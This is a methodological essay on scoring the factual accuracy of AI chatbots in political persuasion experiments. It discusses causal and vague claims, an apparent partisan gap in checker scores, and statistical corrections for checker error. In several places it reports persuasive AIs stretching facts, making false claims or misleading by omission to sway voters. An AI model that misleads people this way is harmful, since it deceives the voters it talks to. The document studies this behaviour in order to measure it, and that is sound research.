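Without a rule for causal claims, a checker may examine one closely and overlook another. Lin and colleagues' checker gave 25 to a message saying that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had led to substantial growth. One reason for the low score was that much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. The checker gave 100 to a message that blamed Trump's policies for abortion restrictions in states such as Arizona. The second link is better documented, because justices Trump appointed helped overturn the national right to abortion, so the higher score may well be fair. But the checker's explanation for the 100 doesn't discuss the link.

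### Value judgements and vague quantities

In the referees' reports published by *Nature*, one referee of Lin and colleagues' paper asked whether an AI's claim that Trump managed the COVID response effectively would be a factual claim or a subjective argument that fact-checking doesn't apply to. The researchers replied with examples from their data and argued that the AI's claims about character rested on factual claims that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such".

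That answer is fair for some of the examples. When one AI praised Harris's "unwavering commitment" to healthcare and other causes, the checker could point out that she had changed her position on healthcare. But the answer doesn't work for the referee's own example. Whether the COVID response was effective depends on whether deaths or jobs matter more and on which countries make a fair comparison, so a checker that scores the claim has to choose a standard for the speaker.

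The simplest rule is to check the facts behind a value judgement and leave the judgement unscored. For "the fare cut was the council's best decision in years", a checker would verify that the council cut fares but would not score "best". Marking such judgements false would count praise as inaccuracy, and scoring them 50 would pull opinionated messages towards the middle of the scale, however accurate their facts were.

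Value judgements may have affected Lin and colleagues' results. In the American experiment, some conversations were about policy and others about the candidates' personal qualities. The regression in their supplement implies that the AI's first messages about policy scored about 8 points higher than those about personal qualities. By the fourth message, the gap had shrunk to under 4 points. The AI may have made more factual errors about character, or the checker may have marked down praise it couldn't verify. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

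In Canada, chatbots told to avoid facts averaged about 76 for accuracy on the messages that received a score, compared with about 81 for the ordinary chatbots. In Poland the gap was under one point, which chance could explain. It isn't clear what an accuracy score of 76 means when a message contains few facts.

Vague quantities have the opposite problem of being too easy to get right. If the AI had written that ridership "rose sharply", most checkers would probably have accepted that description of the true 18% rise. An AI could therefore improve its accuracy score by replacing a wrong number with a vague word, even if participants then imagined a rise of 30%. In Lin and colleagues' examples, a message crediting Harris with programmes that "significantly reduce recidivism rates" scored 85, and the checker didn't assess how large the reduction was.

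Precise claims are easier to refute than vague ones, which could distort comparisons between persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues' prompt for arguing with facts and evidence asked for "data points and research findings". Their prompt for appealing to social norms told the AI to "emphasize growing momentum and social trends", which it could do in much vaguer terms. So an AI may score worse under the first prompt partly because its claims are more precise. Dropping vague claims wouldn't remove this difference. A better rule would have the checker write down the range that a vague word could reasonably cover before looking up the figure.

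### Facts too recent to check

The claim "Bus ridership reached a record last month" may be impossible to check if the operator hasn't published its figures. Such a claim is easier to handle than a forecast because the answer already exists. Researchers can label it "can't tell yet" and check it again later.

A checker may mistake missing evidence for evidence against a claim. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticizes human fact-checkers for this. It argues that a "no evidence" verdict is an opinion, because nobody, human or AI, can search all existing information to prove that no evidence exists. This standard is too strict for well-documented subjects. If a city publishes its fares every year and no list shows a cut, that is good evidence that fares were not cut. The objection is stronger for recent or obscure facts.

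Lin and colleagues' examples include a related error. An AI told a participant that Harris had announced $20 billion for community climate projects. The checker gave the message 44, partly because the investment was not one of her campaign's announced policies. Harris had in fact announced the $20 billion in April 2024, as vice president. In the published passage, the AI doesn't call it a campaign policy, so the checker seems to have tested a claim that the AI didn't make.

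### What was the scorer measuring?

The supplement prints 16 passages with scores and explanations, eight for each candidate. The passages are extracts from longer messages, and some explanations refer to parts the supplement omits. The examples give some idea of what the checker scored highly, but they can't show how often it made a particular kind of mistake across the experiment's 8,134 scores.

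One message is largely speculation about how a woman might perform as president. It cites the polling organisation Pew Research for the finding that 46% of Americans think a woman president would handle education better, but doesn't mention what the other 54% answered. It then praises Harris's "consistent commitment to integrity, honesty, and ethical behavior". The checker gave the message 100, explaining that it contained no factual inaccuracies and kept a speculative tone "rather than stating unverifiable facts", so the speculation counted in its favour.

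The message about Harris's transparency, however, scored 0 because its bias made it "difficult to assess". The checker couldn't verify the central claims of either message, yet it gave one the lowest possible score and the other the highest. The 0 is especially odd because the checker cited a poll in which 47% of voters considered Harris honest and 39% considered Trump honest, which fits the contrast the AI was drawing.

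The penalty for leaving something out also varied a great deal between messages:

| Message | What the checker said was missing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trump on school choice | The criticism that it can take money from public schools | 20 |
| Trump on Social Security and Medicare | His earlier openness to cuts | 75 |
| Trump and trust | The nature of his conviction | 90 |
| Harris on abortion | Nothing | 100 |

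The school choice message's score of 20 is hard to justify as a measure of accuracy, because the explanation for the score identifies no false statements. The message also tells a story about Diana Reyes of Las Vegas, whose son supposedly attended a private school on a voucher. A fact-checker would want to know whether she exists, but the checker objected only that the story was one-sided.

The abortion message, which scored 100, mentions that Arizona reinstated a 160-year-old ban, but the published passage leaves out that the state had repealed it in May 2024, before the experiment began.

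The checker may have rated how closely a message resembled a neutral, well-sourced account, which would fit most of these scores. Messages with several correct facts in a measured tone scored well, and openly partisan messages scored badly whether or not they contained errors. One exception is the passage against taxing unrealised capital gains, which scored 95 even though the checker called it biased. If this reading is roughly right, the scores partly measure style. Averaging thousands of scores would cancel out random inconsistencies, but it wouldn't remove a general tendency to mark down praise or one-sidedness. Such a tendency would matter most in comparisons between conditions that differ in tone, and possibly between political sides.

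### Can political claims be sorted into true and false?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treated statements containing several facts as a single fact and rated predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened. They attributed both practices to an assumption that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them. Lin and colleagues' checker did both when it gave one score to a whole message and a score of 20 to a forecast.

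Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised from anecdotes without measuring how common the problems were. She presented a study that found fact-checking to be highly consistent. She also argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as some political deception is unambiguous.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that agreement between fact-checkers doesn't show they are accurate, because shared political biases could explain it as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored how verifiable facts differ from unverifiable claims about the future and contestable claims about causes.

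Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers can't rule out a shared error, though "as easily" seems too strong. Shared politics might lead them to the same verdict on whether a tax cut worked, but it gives them much less reason to agree on a bus operator's passenger numbers.

Later comparisons support both sides to some extent. Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact, which supports Amazeen. Lim found weaker agreement on statements that fall between true and false, which supports Uscinski, since contestable claims are probably more common among them.

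In research on AI persuasion, how much the scoring rule matters depends on how many claims can't be settled. If a proportion *h* of an AI's claims can't be settled, marking them all false instead of accepting them all lowers the accuracy share by exactly *h*. In the bus message, two claims in five are unsettled, so the share ranges from 40% to 80%. If only 2% of a chatbot's claims were unsettled, the rule would hardly matter and Amazeen's defence would be good enough in practice, but at 30% the choice of rule could matter more than most of the differences between models.

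Hackenburg and colleagues' checker gave each claim a score and an explanation but didn't label its type, so this proportion can't be calculated from the scores. Two people could estimate it by sorting a few hundred randomly chosen claims by type, which would take far less work than checking them.

### True statements that mislead

Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, quotes David Rand saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Two years earlier, Rand worked on a study of how much harm such content can do.

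In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning. They compared false stories that fact-checkers had flagged with unflagged stories that still encouraged scepticism. A typical example of the second kind, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, would be a factual article about a rare case of a healthy young person dying after vaccination.

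Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that the unflagged sceptical content had 46 times the impact of the flagged misinformation. Impact here combines how many people saw a story with how strongly it influenced them (VaccineNation, *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*). The unflagged stories were less persuasive, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*, 2024). People must therefore have viewed the unflagged stories more than 46 times as often as the flagged ones.

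The figure of 46 therefore doesn't apply to a persuasion experiment, where the researchers control who sees what. The flagged falsehoods did more damage per view than the unflagged posts. An unflagged post also isn't necessarily true, because fact-checkers examine only a fraction of what people post.

The best predictor of a story's influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a health risk. An accurate report of one death after vaccination can imply this. A checker that goes through the report claim by claim would confirm that the person was vaccinated, that they died and that the dates are right, and would score the article close to 100. It would not score the implication that vaccines are dangerous, because the article never states it as a claim.

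The short version of the bus message, "After the city halved bus fares in 2022, road deaths fell", works the same way. Every word of it is verifiably true, so it would be wrong to drop it, label it "can't tell", give it 50 or mark it false. A checker could instead write down what a typical reader would conclude, here that lower fares saved lives, and score that as a separate claim under the rule for disputed causes.

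Researchers who run experiments can also check more directly whether a message misled people, by questioning them. After the conversation, they could ask participants what caused the fall in road deaths and how sure they are, and ask the control group the same questions. If the AI's listeners are more confident in a disputed explanation than the control group, the message misled them, whatever its accuracy score. This would measure the harm itself, but only for a few beliefs chosen in advance.

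### Labels for missing context and conflicting evidence

Some checking schemes have labels for contested, unverifiable or misleading claims. In a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, fact-checkers could rate a news article "misleading". Lin and colleagues listed that category as "mixed" when they reused the ratings to test their own checker. The words suggest different faults, since a mixed article contains some errors and a misleading one may contain none. The difference did not affect Lin and colleagues' test, which grouped all labels other than "true" together.

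AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims that Michael Schlichtkrull, Zhijiang Guo and Andreas Vlachos published in 2023, labels each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Human annotators reached a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.619 on these verdicts, compared with 0.38 for Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the AVeriTeC annotators went through several rounds designed to fix problems such as insufficient evidence. Still, they suggest that adding labels for hard cases doesn't have to lead to poor agreement.

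With AVeriTeC's labels, the bus message would have two supported claims, one refuted, one with conflicting evidence and one without enough evidence. These counts are more informative than a single score of 40% or 67%, and readers can still calculate a score from them using whichever rule they prefer.

The combined label is less suitable for persuasion research, however. A speaker who mentions only the one year in which road deaths fell is responsible for that selection, but not for experts' disagreement about why deaths fell. A researcher who wants to know whether persuasive AIs mislead people needs to count these cases separately.

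A separate label for missing context would probably be harder to apply consistently, because a judge has to decide which omissions matter. Persuasive messages leave out most of the other side's case, and experimenters usually tell the AI to argue for one side. AEI objects that a July 2025 FactCheck.org article called Trump's justification for higher tariffs misleading based on one economist's remark and vague references to other experts. Whether or not that objection is fair, a verdict of "misleading" depends on the judge's view of what the full picture is.

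Scorers can narrow the judgement by counting an omission only if adding the missing fact would change what readers conclude from the statement. Adding "researchers dispute the cause" to the short bus message would probably change what readers believe about fares and road deaths. Adding what the scheme costs the council probably wouldn't, even though the cost matters to the wider debate. Researchers could test this by showing the message with the missing fact to one group and without it to another, then comparing what the groups believe.

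## Do accuracy scores favour one political side?

A checker that marks down praise or one-sidedness may score two political sides differently, even when both get their facts right equally often. This matters most for the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the AI arguing for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than the AI arguing for Harris. The AI may have made more false claims when arguing for Trump, or the checker may have judged his side more strictly. It's impossible to tell which from the average scores alone.

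### The gap in four votes

Lin and colleagues compared AIs arguing for opposing sides in three national elections and one state ballot measure. In Canada, the candidates were Mark Carney, a Liberal, and Pierre Poilievre, a Conservative. In Poland, they were Rafał Trzaskowski, a liberal, and Karol Nawrocki, whom the right-wing Law and Justice party supported. The ballot measure, in Massachusetts, was on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. The Canadian and Polish figures below are for chatbots with the ordinary instructions.

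| Vote | AI with the lower scores | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, president | Pro-Trump | 22.5 |
| Poland, president | Pro-Nawrocki | 6.3 |
| Canada, federal election | Pro-Poilievre | 2–3 |
| Massachusetts, psychedelics | No clear difference | 1.0 |

The AI arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower in all three elections. Vargiu and Nai call the claims for right-leaning candidates "substantially more inaccurate" across countries. That description fits the American figures much better than the Canadian ones. In Canada, the gap was 2.9 points for a GPT model, 2.2 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Llama, though the Llama gap could be due to chance. In Poland, it was 7.6 points for GPT and 5.0 for DeepSeek.

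In the Massachusetts psychedelics vote, the median score was 90, and the 95% interval makes a gap of more than 3 points between the two sides unlikely. So the scoring doesn't always produce a gap when two AIs argue opposite sides. This is weak evidence of political neutrality because neither side stood for a party or a candidate.

Differences in topic explain a little of the variation between countries. Canadian and Polish participants discussed only policy, while about half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities. Lin and colleagues' regression implies an American gap of about 18 points on policy and 25 on personal qualities. The policy gap is the fairer one to compare with the other countries, and it is still nearly three times the Polish gap.

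The Canadian result also limits how much of the American gap a general bias against the right could explain. If the scoring took the same number of points off every right-leaning message, that number could be at most about 3, unless the pro-Poilievre AI was really the more accurate of the two. Most of the American gap must therefore come from something specific to Trump or American politics, either in what the AI said or in how the checker handled it.

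### The gap narrows as people talk

The regression also shows how accuracy changed during the American conversations. It assumes a steady change from one message to the next and implies these average scores:

| AI message | Pro-Harris AI | Pro-Trump AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| Second | 89 | 63 | 26 |
| Third | 90 | 73 | 17 |
| Fourth | 92 | 83 | 9 |

The pro-Trump AI's accuracy score rose about 30 points in four messages. A checker that took a fixed number of points off pro-Trump messages wouldn't produce this rise. By the same reasoning as for Canada, such a penalty could be at most about 9 points.

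The pro-Trump AI became more accurate as the conversation continued, which also conflicts with one natural explanation for the partisan gap. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand says AIs that supply the most information also supply the most misinformation because a speaker who needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones". He wasn't discussing that gap, but his explanation could apply to it if fewer good facts support one candidate. That candidate's AI should then become less accurate as it runs out of good facts. Rand's explanation could still hold if the AI put most of its facts into its first message. Counting the claims in each message would show whether it did, but scoring whole messages doesn't provide a count.

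The AI may also have changed its tone. One of the published pro-Trump passages, which scored 90, begins by conceding that Trump's legal challenges "have cast a shadow over him". If the AI conceded more after a participant objected, a checker that scores balanced text higher would have raised its scores even if it made as many factual errors.

### Twelve other models and one checker

The first referee objected that some language models may be more prone to misinformation than others and asked for a comparison. Rand and his co-authors replied by pointing to the several models in the Canadian and Polish experiments and to a new test with 12 other models.

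In this test, the models wrote first replies to 400 participants from the American experiment, 100 for each combination of candidate and type of topic. The researchers tested only first replies because they couldn't rerun the conversations, and because most of the inaccuracies in the experiment were in the AI's first message.

The pro-Trump replies scored lower than the pro-Harris replies for every model, by 48.7 points on average. The comparable figure from the experiment is the 35-point gap in first messages, not the 22.5-point gap across whole conversations. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the original system could search the web, while the 12 models probably wrote from memory.

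The models that Lin and colleagues list had average scores from 38 to 62. If the overall average was about 50, the pro-Harris replies averaged about 74 and the pro-Trump replies about 26, roughly the score the checker gave the passage on Trump's tax reforms.

The 12 models came from American, Chinese and French companies, which is good evidence that the gap isn't a quirk of the system in the main experiment. But the same Perplexity model scored all the replies. If it was too strict with pro-Trump text, the gap would have appeared in every comparison, so the test gives almost no evidence about whether the checker was biased.

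The timing of the test may also have increased the gap. The researchers identify which models were proprietary "as of February 2025", so they probably ran the test around then, when Trump was already president. The checker searched the live web and may have compared campaign-season claims about him with news from his time in office. Harris had left office, so there was less new material to contradict claims about her.

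None of the referees asked whether the checker favoured one political side, though the second referee came closest with the question about Trump's COVID response. Vargiu and Nai, who signed one of the referee reports, praised the use of both Perplexity and politically balanced "human coders". But those coders were participants who had only rated their agreement with verdicts they had already seen. When the first referee later asked the researchers to clearly separate planned from exploratory analyses, they labelled the accuracy analyses "post hoc", meaning not registered in advance, and called them less certain.

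### Did the AI say more false things for Trump?

Ignorance is an unlikely cause, though it is the most literal reading of the imbalance in knowledge that Vargiu and Nai suggest. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, nine months before Harris entered the race, so the model should have known less about her campaign than about Trump's. The pro-Harris AI made this kind of mistake when it said she supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped. If a lack of knowledge caused most of the errors, the pro-Harris AI should have made more errors than the pro-Trump AI.

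The evidence itself could instead favour one candidate. An AI defending a candidate on a topic where the evidence is against him must either concede the point or stretch the facts, and the researchers' instruction to persuade may have pushed it towards stretching them. This would produce a real gap in accuracy even if the model knew both candidates equally well.

Lin and colleagues' published examples support this explanation less than one would expect. They include four passages for each candidate that scored below 50. The clearest factual errors are on Harris's side, in the passages on her healthcare policy and her "unwavering" commitments. On Trump's side, the checker objected in three passages to one-sidedness, a hopeful forecast and disputed credit for economic growth. The fourth passage praised his integrity and scored 0 because it ignored "well-documented instances of Trump's dishonesty".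 The checker's explanation for that score contains the phrase "sources such as" but names no source.

Eight passages can't represent thousands of messages, but they give some reason to doubt that invented figures account for most of the gap. So does one of the researchers' own examples in the article. They report that Perplexity rated the passage on Trump's tax reforms as inaccurate because it relied on "a biased selection of facts", and the facts in a biased selection can all be true.

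### Does the checker lean, or do its sources?

A checker with web search depends on what others have written, and fact-checkers have written a great deal about Trump, including the *Washington Post*'s list of his false or misleading claims. When an AI makes a claim in his favour, a search is therefore likely to find an article disputing something similar. Often the article will be right and the AI's claim false. But the checker may also mark down a careful claim because it resembles a careless one that fact-checkers have rejected.

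This could explain why the gap is much smaller in Canada and Poland, where there are presumably fewer published fact-checks of the candidates. But a real difference in accuracy could explain the smaller gap equally well, if Trump's record is unusually hard to defend truthfully.

The checker gave the attack on Harris's tax proposal a 95 and the praise of her transparency a 0. These scores are evidence against a large, consistent bias against pro-Trump text, but a bias of 5 or 10 points wouldn't be visible in so few cases.

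Lin and colleagues could use data they already have to test whether Perplexity's accuracy scores favour one political side. They reported how well the checker agreed with professionals on the 207 news articles, but only for both sides combined. They could compare the two sets of scores separately for articles that favour the left and the right. If the checker scored right-leaning articles 10 points lower than the professionals did and left-leaning articles about the same, that would be strong evidence that it is stricter with the right. However, the professionals might share the checker's politics, in which case the comparison would understate the lean.

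Another test is to change the party and keep the facts the same. A researcher could give the checker two versions of the false ridership claim in the invented bus message, one in which a left-wing council cut the fares and one in which a right-wing council did. The error is the same size in both, so any consistent difference in score would come from the party label. With real claims, the researcher would need many closely matched pairs, because no two councils have identical records.

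### Are one side's claims harder to verify?

The case for one candidate may rely more on claims about character, motives and disputed causes, which a checker can't easily confirm. In the test with 12 models, replies scored about 4 points lower on personal qualities than on policy, and the gap between the candidates was about 9 points wider on personal qualities. These results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the models made more factual errors about Trump's character.

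Better evidence comes from the chatbots that the researchers told to avoid facts. If false figures and events were the main cause of the gap between the two sides' scores, the gap should clearly shrink when the AI stops using them. In Canada it grew from 2.2 points to 7.2, mainly because the pro-Poilievre AI's average fell from about 80 to 72. In Poland it fell from 6.3 to 5.2, a change that chance could explain. So neither country showed a clear drop, and the Canadian result suggests that the scores also reflected something other than facts.

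Another Polish condition told the AI to use arguments with broad appeal instead of tailoring them to the participant. The gap there was 11.7 points, almost double the ordinary 6.3. The instruction didn't mention accuracy, yet it widened the gap by more than the entire gap in Canada. A partisan gap measured under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to the gap under another.

Researchers could separate these effects by sorting claims by type before comparing the two sides. If the pro-Trump AI also scored much lower on dates, votes and published statistics, it probably got more facts wrong. If the gap appeared only in claims about motives and disputed causes, the way contested claims were scored would be the more likely reason.

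### Did the scoring leave out different messages?

The gap could also arise if a different selection of messages was scored for each side. At four messages each, the 2,306 American participants would have received 9,224 AI messages, but the regression includes only 8,134 scores. About one message in eight has no score in the regression, perhaps because it contained nothing to check.

The missing messages can't account for most of the gap. Even if every one of them was pro-Trump and deserved an accuracy score of 100, including them would raise the pro-Trump AI's average by about 8 points, roughly a third of the gap. The real effect is almost certainly much smaller.

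Selection could matter more in studies that extract individual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told their extractor to skip common knowledge, nearly all of which is true. Suppose two AIs each make ten claims, and eight of each AI's claims are true. If four of the first AI's true claims are common knowledge and none of the second's are, the extractor leaves the first with four true claims out of six (67%) and the second with eight out of ten (80%). A political side that relied more on familiar facts would look less accurate for that reason alone. Researchers could check for this by reporting how many claims the extractor kept and dropped for each side.

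### A direct test of the American gap

The pro-Trump AI probably really was less accurate, since the gap in scores appeared with every model and was largest in the AI's first messages. The size of the difference is uncertain because a single checker produced all the American scores and seems to have lowered scores for one-sidedness as well as error.

Professional fact-checkers could measure how much of the 22.5-point gap comes from Perplexity's checking by scoring 100 messages from each AI without seeing Perplexity's verdicts. A sample of that size should show any difference in Perplexity's strictness towards the two AIs to within about 4 or 5 points, which is precise enough to tell whether that difference accounts for half of the gap or almost none of it. Half of the fact-checkers should lean left and half right, with separate results for each half, so that readers can see whether the answer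 depends on the fact-checkers' politics.

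## How do claim scores become one accuracy figure?

Once every claim has a score, researchers need to combine the scores into one figure that readers can compare across models. They have to choose which scores to average, how much weight to give each conversation, and whether to correct for the checker's mistakes. Each choice can change the result by several points for the same messages.

### The average score and the accuracy share

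The two usual figures are the mean of the claim scores and the accuracy share, which is the percentage of claims that score above 50. Suppose a checker scores the claims in the invented bus message as follows, and the researchers leave out the message's forecast about other cities.

| Claim | Score | Accurate under the 50-point rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The city halved its bus fares in 2022. | 100 | Yes |
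| Ridership rose 30% in a year. | 20 | No |
| Road deaths fell. | 100 | Yes |
| Road deaths fell because fewer people drove. | 50 | No |

The mean score is 67.5 and the accuracy share is 50%. The disputed cause counts as inaccurate because it scores exactly 50. A score of 51 would have raised the share to 75% and the mean by a quarter of a point. Leaving out the disputed cause gives a mean of 73.3 and a share of 67%.

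The share therefore depends heavily on claims near the cut-off, and differences in score elsewhere don't affect it. An AI whose three claims score 55 each has a share of 100% and a mean of 55. An AI with scores of 100, 100 and 45 has a share of 67% and a mean of 82. Most people would trust the second AI more, but its share is lower.

The share of accurate claims is easier to explain to readers, though. "Four claims in five were accurate" has a fairly clear meaning, while a mean score of 77 could mean that all the claims are roughly right, or that some are fully accurate and others are made up.

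Hackenburg and colleagues report substantively the same results on both scales, and the published comparisons support this. The table shows three of them. In the two Llama comparisons, the researchers either had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, or trained the persuading model on conversations that had changed people's minds.

| Comparison | Change in mean score | Change in accuracy share |
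|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | −10.4 | −12.5 |
| Llama models, with a second model picking replies | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Llama models, with training on persuasive conversations | +3.7 | +4.9 |

The share and the mean move in the same direction every time, but the share moves 20–35% further. A 10-point gap in one study and a 12-point gap in another may not be comparable if the studies used different scales.

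The overall figures also give some idea of how the scores are spread. Failing claims can only average between 0 and 50, so with a mean of 77 and 81% of claims passing, the passing claims must average between 83 and 95. If the newer GPT-4o differed from the older one only in having more failing claims, the ratio of 10.4 to 12.5 would imply that failing claims score about 83 points lower than passing ones, which fits averages of about 10 for failing claims and 93 for passing ones. Most scores would then be near the ends of the scale, and moving the cut-off to 40 or 60 would change little.

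But the newer version's passing claims may also have scored slightly lower than the older version's, which would put more scores in the middle. Publishing the share of claims counted as accurate at several cut-offs would settle this with almost no extra work.

### Averaging over claims or over conversations

Suppose an AI makes two claims in one conversation, both accurate, and twenty in another, ten of them accurate. Averaging over claims gives 12 out of 22, or 55%. Averaging over conversations gives 75%, the midpoint between 100% and 50%.

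The 55% describes the AI's claims, and the 75% describes what a typical listener heard. The two figures are the same only if accuracy is unrelated to how many claims the AI makes. In persuasion experiments, accuracy and the number of claims are related, because telling the AI to use facts and evidence leads it to make many more claims, a smaller share of which are accurate.

In the third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations under the facts instruction averaged 21.8 claims, while those in which the AI appealed to the participant's moral values averaged 2.1. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions, so about an eighth of the conversations had the facts instruction, but they produced about 29% of the claims.

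For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the paper gives an accuracy share of 62% under the facts instruction and 78% under the other instructions. Weighting these shares by number of conversations gives about 76%. Weighting them by number of claims gives at most 74%, because this model made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. The difference is only 2 points, but it would be larger if long conversations were also less accurate than short ones under the same instruction.

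A participant's exposure to false claims also depends on how many there are, which neither average measures. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive. These averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the conversations they were chosen from. The inaccurate share is not quite double, but multiplying the figures gives roughly 6.8 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, over seven times as many.

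The number of false claims better measures how much false information reached people, while their share of all claims better measures how much a listener can trust any one claim. Reporting both, along with the average number of claims, lets readers answer either question.

### Conversations without any claims

A conversation with no fact-checkable claims has no accuracy share, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Hackenburg and colleagues left these conversations out. For the Llama models in the second experiment, they analyzed claim counts in about 19,400 conversations and accuracy in about 14,600, so about a quarter of the conversations probably had no fact-checkable claims. The proportion was similar for the commercial models in the third experiment.

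Leaving out conversations with no claims is reasonable when describing a single model, but riskier when comparing two conditions, because the condition can affect which conversations remain. For example, picking the most persuasive replies added about 1.2 claims per conversation, so it must have put claims in some conversations that would otherwise have had none.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 conversations contain claims under ordinary conditions, and that their accuracy shares average 80%. A new training method leaves those 70 unchanged but adds a few claims to another 10 conversations, whose accuracy shares average 60%. The overall average falls to 77.5%, even though the original 70 conversations are as accurate as before. This 2.5-point drop is about as large as the 2.2 points in the table.

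The training did add false claims, so it isn't wrong to say that it made things worse. But the AI getting more of its facts wrong is a different finding from the AI starting to make claims in conversations where it used to make none. Reporting the proportion of conversations with at least one claim in each condition would help to tell them apart.

### First messages and later ones

In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, accuracy rose from one message to the next. Their regression implies that average accuracy for both sides together was about 71 for the first message and 79 across all four. A study that scored only the first message would therefore report a figure about 8 points lower for the same AI.

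The rise can also distort comparisons within a study if people talk for different lengths of time. A participant who left after two of the AI's messages would have seen messages averaging about 73. If one version of the AI kept people talking longer, its average would include more of the later, more accurate messages, and it would look more accurate for that reason alone. The American experiment avoids this problem because everyone had the same number of rounds. Conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues ran from two to ten turns, but it isn't clear whether accuracy also rose with each turn. Reporting an average for each message number alongside the overall figure would show any such pattern.

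### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

All these averages treat the checker's verdicts as correct. A checker makes two kinds of mistake, failing claims that are true and passing claims that are false, and the two partly cancel out in the accuracy share. Let *p* be the true share of accurate claims, *s* the rate at which true claims pass, and *t* the rate at which false claims fail. Then

observed share = *s* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*)

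Suppose 800 of an AI's 1,000 claims are true, and the checker passes 90% of true claims and fails 70% of false ones. It passes 720 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, so the observed share is 78%. Solving the equation for *p* recovers the true figure:

*p* = (observed share + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1) = (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, which also miss some real cases and flag some false ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for studies in which one language model grades another, with the same 90% and 70% as their example. At those rates, the checker's uncorrected figure is too high for an AI whose true share is below 75% and too low for one above it. An AI with a true share of 50% would appear to have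 60%, and one with 90% would appear to have 84%.

The checker's mistakes therefore make AIs look more alike than they are. With these rates, every observed gap is 60% of the true one, so the 12.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would mean a true gap of about 21 points. This assumes the checker makes mistakes at the same rates for both versions. If it doesn't, the observed gap could be larger than the true one.

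Hackenburg and colleagues validated their checker with correlations, which don't give *s* or *t*. The table shows what their overall share of 81% would mean under a few plausible rates.

| | Checker fails 70% of false claims | Checker fails 90% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of true claims | 85% | 89% |
| Passes 95% of true claims | 78% | 84% |
| Passes 100% of true claims | 73% | 79% |

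The true share could thus be anywhere from 73% to 89%, even with a checker that most people would consider good. Sampling uncertainty is tiny by comparison, because the researchers had so many conversations. Their standard errors describe how much accuracy varied between conversations and don't account for the checker's mistakes. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test items, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true share.

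The correction works badly when the checker is poor. The divisor, *s* + *t* − 1, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes true and false claims equally often. If the divisor is 0.1, a 2-point error in the observed share becomes a 20-point error in the corrected share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can make the worse of two models look better if the judge is poor and researchers apply the same error rates to both models.

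In these formulas, "true" also means "judged true by the human checkers". Lee and colleagues assume that these checkers agree, or that a set procedure resolves their disagreements. But professional fact-checkers often disagree about political claims, and their mistakes would make a model checker's error rates look worse than they are. The correction can only estimate the accuracy figure that these professionals would have produced if they had checked every claim.

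### How not to estimate the error rates

To estimate *s* and *t*, researchers need some claims that people have also checked. How they choose those claims affects the calculation, and the obvious method can give wrong results.

Checkers pass most claims, so a random sample contains few failed ones. Sampling 100 passed and 100 failed claims instead provides more failed ones, but it distorts the estimates of the checker's accuracy. With the checker from the example above, people would find that about 92 of the passed claims and 36 of the failed claims are true. The checker would then appear to pass 92 of 128 true claims (72%) and fail 64 of 72 false ones (89%), when the real rates are 90% and 70%. Putting the wrong rates into the formula gives a share of true claims of 110%, which is impossible.

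The sample shows how far to trust each of the checker's verdicts. People agreed with 92% of its passes and found that 36% of the claims it failed were true. The checker passed 78% of all claims and failed 22%, so the estimated accuracy is 0.78 × 0.92 + 0.22 × 0.36, or about 80%.

The 198 validation messages from Hackenburg and colleagues could lead to the same mistake, because the researchers chose them to have evenly spread scores. Calculating error rates from them would first require weighting each message by how common its score was.

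### Checking a random sample

A simpler approach is to have people check a random sample of the claims and use the difference between their verdicts and the model's to correct the overall figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method, which makes no assumptions about how the model reaches its verdicts. For an accuracy share, the estimate is

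model's share on all claims + (people's share on the sample − model's share on the sample)

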